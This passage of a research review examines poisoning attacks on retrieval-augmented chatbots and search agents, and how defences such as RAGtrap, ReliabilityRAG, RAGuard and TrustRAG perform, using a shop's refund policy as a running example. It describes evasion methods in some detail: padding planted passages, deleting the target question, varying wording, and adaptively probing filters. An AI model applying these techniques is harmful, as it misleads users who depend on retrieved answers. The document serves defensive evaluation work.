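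In practice, forged and genuine documents often share a supplier. If someone breaks into the shop's website, the forged notice and the genuine policy both come from the shop, and revoking the shop as a supplier removes both. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect in a small simulated case. Removing everything from the affected source caught all the planted items, with a collateral removal rate of about 83%. Removing only the affected batch reduced that rate to 43%, and removing only the exact items reduced it to zero. An operator therefore needs to record when and how each document arrived, as well as who supplied it.

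Tracing also requires an exact copy of the text. RAGtrap identified the supplier of 99% of planted passages when the analyst took them from the database. When half of the passages had a random change, such as different formatting, that share fell to 50%. In the five failures among 500 unaltered passages, two suppliers had provided identical text, in which case RAGtrap names neither. Operators can avoid most failures by logging which chunks the system retrieved for each answer.

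A RAGtrap lookup took 79 microseconds. Two methods that use a language model to find the passages behind a false answer took 65 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per passage, but they do a different job. They work without records and can identify suspicious passages, whereas RAGtrap needs someone to identify those passages first. RAGtrap also relies on the rest of the system to clean up summaries, caches and graph descriptions.

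### Holding back new documents

Thorough checks take time, and an operator has to decide whether users can see a document in the meantime. Hiding it until the checks finish is safer against forgeries, but it also delays genuine corrections. If the shop replaces a 60-day policy with a 30-day one and a person takes two days to approve the change, the chatbot will give the old answer for those two days. Removing the old policy at once would leave the chatbot with no answer.

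Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared several policies on 600 newsgroup posts with planted passages while checks were running behind. The counts are medians over five runs, and the checker made no mistakes in this test.

| Treatment of new documents | Times a planted passage appeared in results |
|---|---|
| Show at once, never check | 49 |
| Show at once, remove after a failed check | 34 |
| Show at once, hide after one second if still unchecked | 7 |
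| Check first, then show | 0 |

Checking first prevented every appearance but delayed harmless documents by 6.3 seconds when checks fell behind, compared with 0.6 seconds when they kept up. The researchers' own method, in the third row, made new documents available within 3 milliseconds, but when checks fell behind, it hid all the harmless ones too, typically for 5.3 seconds. A correction that appears, vanishes and returns may confuse users more than one that arrives a few seconds late.

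A delay of seconds matters for a live news feed but not for a refund policy, so the bigger risk for the shop is a checker that makes mistakes. When the researchers tried a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the kind it was built for but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also refused 65 of 320 harmless documents, so a checker like this could keep out a genuine correction until somebody noticed. Delaying a document helps only if a check that can find the problem runs during the delay.

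An operator can reduce this drawback by handling signed and unsigned documents differently. A signed correction from the shop could go to the front of the queue, while an unsigned notice about refunds waits for a person to review it. A signed withdrawal could hide the old policy immediately, while the chatbot tells customers that the terms are under review. Withdrawals would have to be signed, because otherwise a forger could use false ones to remove correct documents.

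### Company documents and the open web

Signing suits a company's own corpus because the company knows who should issue its documents. It can give keys to its legal department, personnel office and main suppliers, replace a key when an employee leaves, and specify which departments may issue each kind of policy. It can also realistically reject unsigned documents, because someone can ask the author to sign them.

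On the open web, the same rule would exclude most useful pages. Young and colleagues note that C2PA's signed histories work for text only in limited cases, such as Office documents and PDF files, so an ordinary help page would usually have none. A search agent that treated every unsigned page as suspect would lose pages from honest small publishers as well as forged ones.

Signing more documents wouldn't settle whom to trust, either. A forger can create a key as easily as the shop can, and a signature from an unfamiliar key shows only that the key's holder signed the page. Somebody has to connect the key to a real organization and decide which questions that organization can answer. On a site where users write the content, the site's signature would cover a stranger's comment as well as an editor's article.

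On the web, control of a domain is often the best available substitute for a signature. A search agent can prioritize the shop's own domain for questions about its refunds, if it already knows the correct address. The task is easier for the shop's chatbot, which can restrict refund answers to policies signed by the shop and use web pages only for questions on which the shop has no authority, such as how to wash a coat.

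## Filtering suspicious passages, and how tests of filters mislead

Most web pages and many company files have no signature, so a system that uses them has to judge passages by their content and by how well they agree with each other. A filter can do this between retrieval and answering, and block passages that look false. Researchers have published many such filters, some with detection rates close to 100%, but those rates can depend on how the researchers wrote the false test passages.

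### How ReliabilityRAG chooses passages

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a filter for AI web search that keeps the largest group of passages that agree with each other. It works in four steps:

1. The language model answers the question separately from each passage. If it replies "I don't know", the software drops that passage.
2. A second model, trained to recognize contradictions between statements, compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the software marks the two passages as conflicting.
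3. The software finds the largest group with no conflicts inside it. If several groups tie, it takes the one with the highest-ranked passages, because it treats search rank as a sign of reliability.
4. The language model answers the question again, using only that group.

Twenty passages can form about a million groups, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Generating the separate answers takes longer. With ten passages and a small model, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

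Suppose a search for the shop's refund period returns five passages, listed here in rank order. The genuine ones give 30 days and the forged ones give 90. A passage marked "none" doesn't answer the question, so the software drops it.

| Refund periods, by rank | Group kept | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 90, 30, 90 | 1st, 2nd and 4th | 30 days |
| 30, 90, 90, 30, none | 1st and 4th | 30 days |
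| 90, 30, 30, 90, none | 1st and 4th | 90 days |
| 30, 30, 90, 90, 90 | 3rd, 4th and 5th | 90 days |

Three forgeries that give the same answer win even when genuine passages hold the top two ranks, because rank only breaks ties. But the forgeries have to agree. If they gave 90, 120 and 365 days, the two genuine passages would win.

As with RAGShield, a genuine change can look like an error. If the shop announces its 30-day limit on one page but forgets to update three others that give 60 days, the filter will remove the announcement.

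### What the guarantee assumes

The researchers prove that the filter keeps exactly the genuine passages if they outnumber the false ones and the contradiction checker makes no mistakes. This is because all the genuine passages agree, and each false passage contradicts all of them. A group of passages that don't contradict each other can therefore include a false passage only if all its passages are false, so it is smaller than the genuine group.

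A second proof allows the checker to make mistakes, provided they are independent and rare. Under those conditions, if at most a fifth of the passages are false, the chance of keeping a false one shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. With 12 genuine passages, the checker's false reports of contradiction must stay below about 4% of pairs of genuine passages. This limit gets stricter as passages are added, so a checker with a fixed error rate will eventually exceed it.

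Simulations gave a more practical estimate. The simulated checker wrongly reported a contradiction in 5% of genuine pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The chance of keeping a false passage stayed near zero until about 3 of 10 passages, or 7 of 20, were false.

Both proofs count only passages that answer the question. In one of the researchers' datasets, 26% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Ten results might therefore include only two or three that support it, so three forgeries could match or outnumber them.

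### Results with one false passage

In one test, the attacker replaced one of ten passages with a false account, repeated ten times. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a news question set.

| Defence | No attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 37% | 57% |
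| AstuteRAG | 60% | 39% | 54% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

RobustRAG also gets an answer from each passage separately, but combines the answers by their keywords. ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack, which is an advantage over the other defences here. When the false passage ranked first, however, AstuteRAG scored 66% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and ReliabilityRAG scored 60%.

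For longer lists, the researchers built a version that draws 20 random pairs of passages, favouring high ranks, gets an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest group of answers that agree. With 50 passages and a small model, the attack success rate on RealtimeQA was about 22% when the false passage ranked first and about 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG and AstuteRAG both did better than this version when the false passage ranked first.

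Shen and colleagues accept this weakness because they assume the top search result is hard for an attacker to control. That assumption is reasonable when a new website has to compete with established ones, but it is weaker in a data void or on a popular page where anybody can comment.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the contradiction check and makes the planted passage support both the right and wrong answers. When it ranked first, this passage got into the final group for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the right answer. This was only one attempt at evasion, and the researchers point out that a passage could also seem harmless when the model reads it alone but mislead it alongside other passages.

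### The question at the start of the poison

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports a much worse result for its own version of the ReliabilityRAG filter. On questions from Natural Questions, the filter missed 94% of the planted passages and removed 46% of the genuine ones. But the attack planted five passages per question and the system retrieved ten, so the false passages could easily form the largest group that agreed. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover this attack, and the result doesn't contradict the original tests.

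Their main finding is that a filter can score well in tests just by checking whether a passage contains the user's question. The PoisonedRAG software starts each planted passage with the exact target question so that the retriever finds it, and genuine documents seldom contain a user's exact question.

Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the passages released with PoisonedRAG and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of them, compared with 99% before. The corpus had only 24,295 documents, and the researchers expect that fewer of the passages would be retrieved from a corpus of millions.

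| Filter | Planted passages missed, with the question | Missed, without it | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for the question | 0% | 88% | 2–3% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6–7% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 3–12% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

The first filter is a deliberately crude check that the researchers added for comparison, and it beat RAGuard on the unmodified passages. RAGuard measures how similar a passage is to the question and how predictable its text is. Deleting the question from the planted passages removed much of what made them stand out.

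RAGDefender and TrustRAG were less affected because they look for clusters of similar passages. PoisonedRAG's five texts per question form such a cluster, but a single planted passage does not.

The perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts poorly. It missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages, which a language model had written fluently, but it missed only 6% of the passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from templates for a medical corpus. Someone who tested the filter only on the medical passages would have thought it nearly perfect.

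The researchers examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used poison that contained the question, and five used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a text repeated several times. ReliabilityRAG is among those five, although its filter compares answers and doesn't look for repetition. Two used another kind of poison that didn't contain the question, and for the other six, the published material wasn't enough to classify the poison. The tests of the 13 defences where the poison had a known giveaway can't rule out that the defence relies on it, but these counts don't show that it does.

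### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages the defence removed at the setting its designers would use. Even a small percentage can matter. Suppose one retrieved passage in 1,000 is false, and a filter blocks 95% of the false passages and 5% of the genuine ones. It will remove about 50 genuine passages for every false one it blocks. If a prompt has ten genuine passages and the errors are independent, the filter will remove at least one of them about 40% of the time.

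Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and block those above a threshold. Researchers often summarize the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can stay high even when the filter no longer blocks anything.

These made-up scores show how. The threshold is 0.50, and the forger has padded the notices so that they look more like ordinary documents.

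| Passage | Score before padding | Score after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Help page | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Forged notice A | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Forged notice B | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The forged notices get the highest scores before and after the padding, so AUROC is 1 in both columns. But the filter blocks both notices before the padding and neither afterwards.

Something similar happened on the medical corpus. Kumar and Sahaym had trained their own filter, which learned that short passages were usually planted. When they padded the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words, AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, but the share of planted passages that the filter missed rose from 0% to 99%. Lowering the threshold until the filter blocked 5% of genuine passages reduced the misses to 32%, so an operator who noticed the problem could have partly fixed it. TrustRAG's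 first stage, which gives no scores from which to calculate AUROC, also went from missing none of the planted passages to missing 83%.

This shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. A different kind of model trained on the same features missed none of the padded passages. With RAGuard, deleting the question from PoisonedRAG's passages also made the ranking much worse. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.76, and moving the threshold barely helped. The tests used 40 questions per corpus, and most of the filters were the researchers' own versions of other people's.

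### What the attack success rate hides

A low attack success rate (ASR) can also mislead, because an answer that isn't the attacker's may still be wrong. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and 7 defences on the same sets of questions. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen false answer, and six to make the system refuse. The table shows results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

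| Defence | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| InstructRAG | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 27% |

Neither the perplexity filter nor one that checks the length of each passage's vector changed the attack success rate (ASR) by more than two percentage points for any of the seven attacks that aimed for a specific answer. TrustRAG reduced the ASR to 3–6%, but 22–27% of its answers were neither correct nor the attacker's, so ASR alone overstates how well it served users.

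TrustRAG may also have been removing nearly every passage. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for its first stage on PoisonedRAG's passages, with five per question, and it left none for 84 of 100 questions. In most of those cases all five were planted, so removing them was correct. With no passages left, a model can still use its training to answer a question that Wikipedia covers, but not one about the shop's refund period, so the 68% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the defence would work for the shop.

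Adding genuine passages to the corpus was also effective in the 2025 benchmark. The largest additions cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 3% and the rewritten CorruptRAG attack's from 88% to 20%, because the genuine passages displaced most of the planted ones from the prompt. CorruptRAG had resisted a smaller addition of correct passages in its designers' own test. A shop with one refund policy can't easily supply that many genuine passages, and copies of an old policy would displace the new one in the same way.

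### Refusals and other wrong answers

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) count four outcomes separately: the correct answer, the attacker's answer, a refusal ("abstention"), and any other answer ("drift"). In a Sybil attack, a single attacker pretends to be many people. Here the attacker plants six passages that support the same false answer in different words, a form of synthetic consensus.

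In one part of the test, every prompt contained the six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer and two others. Two models had almost the same ASR:

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| Attacker's answer | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 36.0% | 19.5% |
| Another answer | 23.8% | 41.0% |

A refusal sends the shop's customer to a member of staff, whereas another answer might be an invented limit of 14 days. The gap between these two models is probably smaller than it looks, because a length limit cut off some of GPT-OSS-120B's answers. The scoring also counted some correct answers as drift because their wording didn't exactly match a list of accepted answers.

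Lee and Kim emphasize that refusals and other answers made up 47–66% of the results when the planted passages had to compete for places in the prompt. But these outcomes made up 52–71% of the results without an attack, and the attack's effect is the change from that baseline, not the total. For Qwen2.5-72B with one of the retrievers, refusals fell from 20% to 14% under attack, perhaps because the planted passages gave the model material for an answer.

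Planted passages were much more effective when their wording varied. On 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer in 4.0% of cases with six nearly identical passages and in 22.8% with six varied ones. SearchGEO also found that copies added less than different pages did. The Heidelberg experiment, in which the models had to choose one of two answers, did not find this.

Varied wording also defeats simple filters for duplicates. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-copies but none of the varied groups. A filter based on embedding similarity caught 86% of the varied groups, but it also wrongly flagged 1.8% of genuine pairs on the same topic. Ten passages make 45 pairs, so if all ten were genuine and on one topic, and the errors were independent, the filter would flag at least one pair in 56% of prompts.

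### What a sound test must contain

A test of misplaced trust should run every question with and without the attack, and should include genuine documents that look like attacks. For the shop, the corpus would always hold the current 30-day policy, and the tester would add one document at a time:

| Added document | What is false | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30 days |
| New 90-day notice from a stranger using the shop's name | Issuer | 30 days |
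| The same notice, issued by the shop today | Nothing | 90 days |
| Withdrawn 60-day policy, back on the help page | Its claim to be in force | 30 days |
| The same policy with today's date | Date, and its claim to be in force | 30 days |
| The same policy with its true dates, for an earlier purchase it covers | Nothing | 60 days |

The stranger's notice and the shop's notice have identical text, so any difference between the answers must come from the source. AuthorityBench and the 317-reversal benchmark use similar comparisons, changing only the citation on a claim or the date for which the model has to answer. The test must also give the system the evidence it would have in practice, such as the page's domain, the result of a signature check or the dates when a policy applies. Without that evidence, the system could only guess which notice came from the shop.

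Tests of filters can easily leave out genuine official updates. Kumar and Sahaym planned to include them but dropped that part, and they acknowledge that their tests never distinguish poison from a real correction. Attacks such as CorruptRAG present their false answer as a correction, so a filter might stop them by rejecting every correction. Adding the shop's own 90-day notice to the test would reveal this, because the filter would reject it too.

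A filter should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and can adapt to it. When Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker try up to 500 variations of each passage against their filter and learn which ones got through, 98% of the final passages passed, compared with 3% of the originals. Testers also have to check that altered passages still work as attacks. In another test, the researchers removed the question from the medical passages and made their length normal. Their filter missed every altered passage that the system retrieved, but the system retrieved only 18% of the altered passages.

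The results should show correct answers, the attacker's answers, refusals and other wrong answers separately, each next to its rate without an attack. A refusal is a failure when the current policy is in the prompt, but it may be the best response when the only document is a stranger's notice. The number of cases also matters, because a system that makes no mistakes in 40 cases could still have a true error rate of about 7%.

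None of the test suites described so far covers fake authority, replay and temporal spoofing together. SearchGEO has forged institutions but no withdrawn documents. The 317-reversal benchmark has withdrawn advice, false "most current" headings and wrong dates, but no impersonated issuers. To cover all three, an operator would have to use several suites, and even then would miss attacks that combine the methods, such as a withdrawn policy with a new date and a forged endorsement from a consumer agency.
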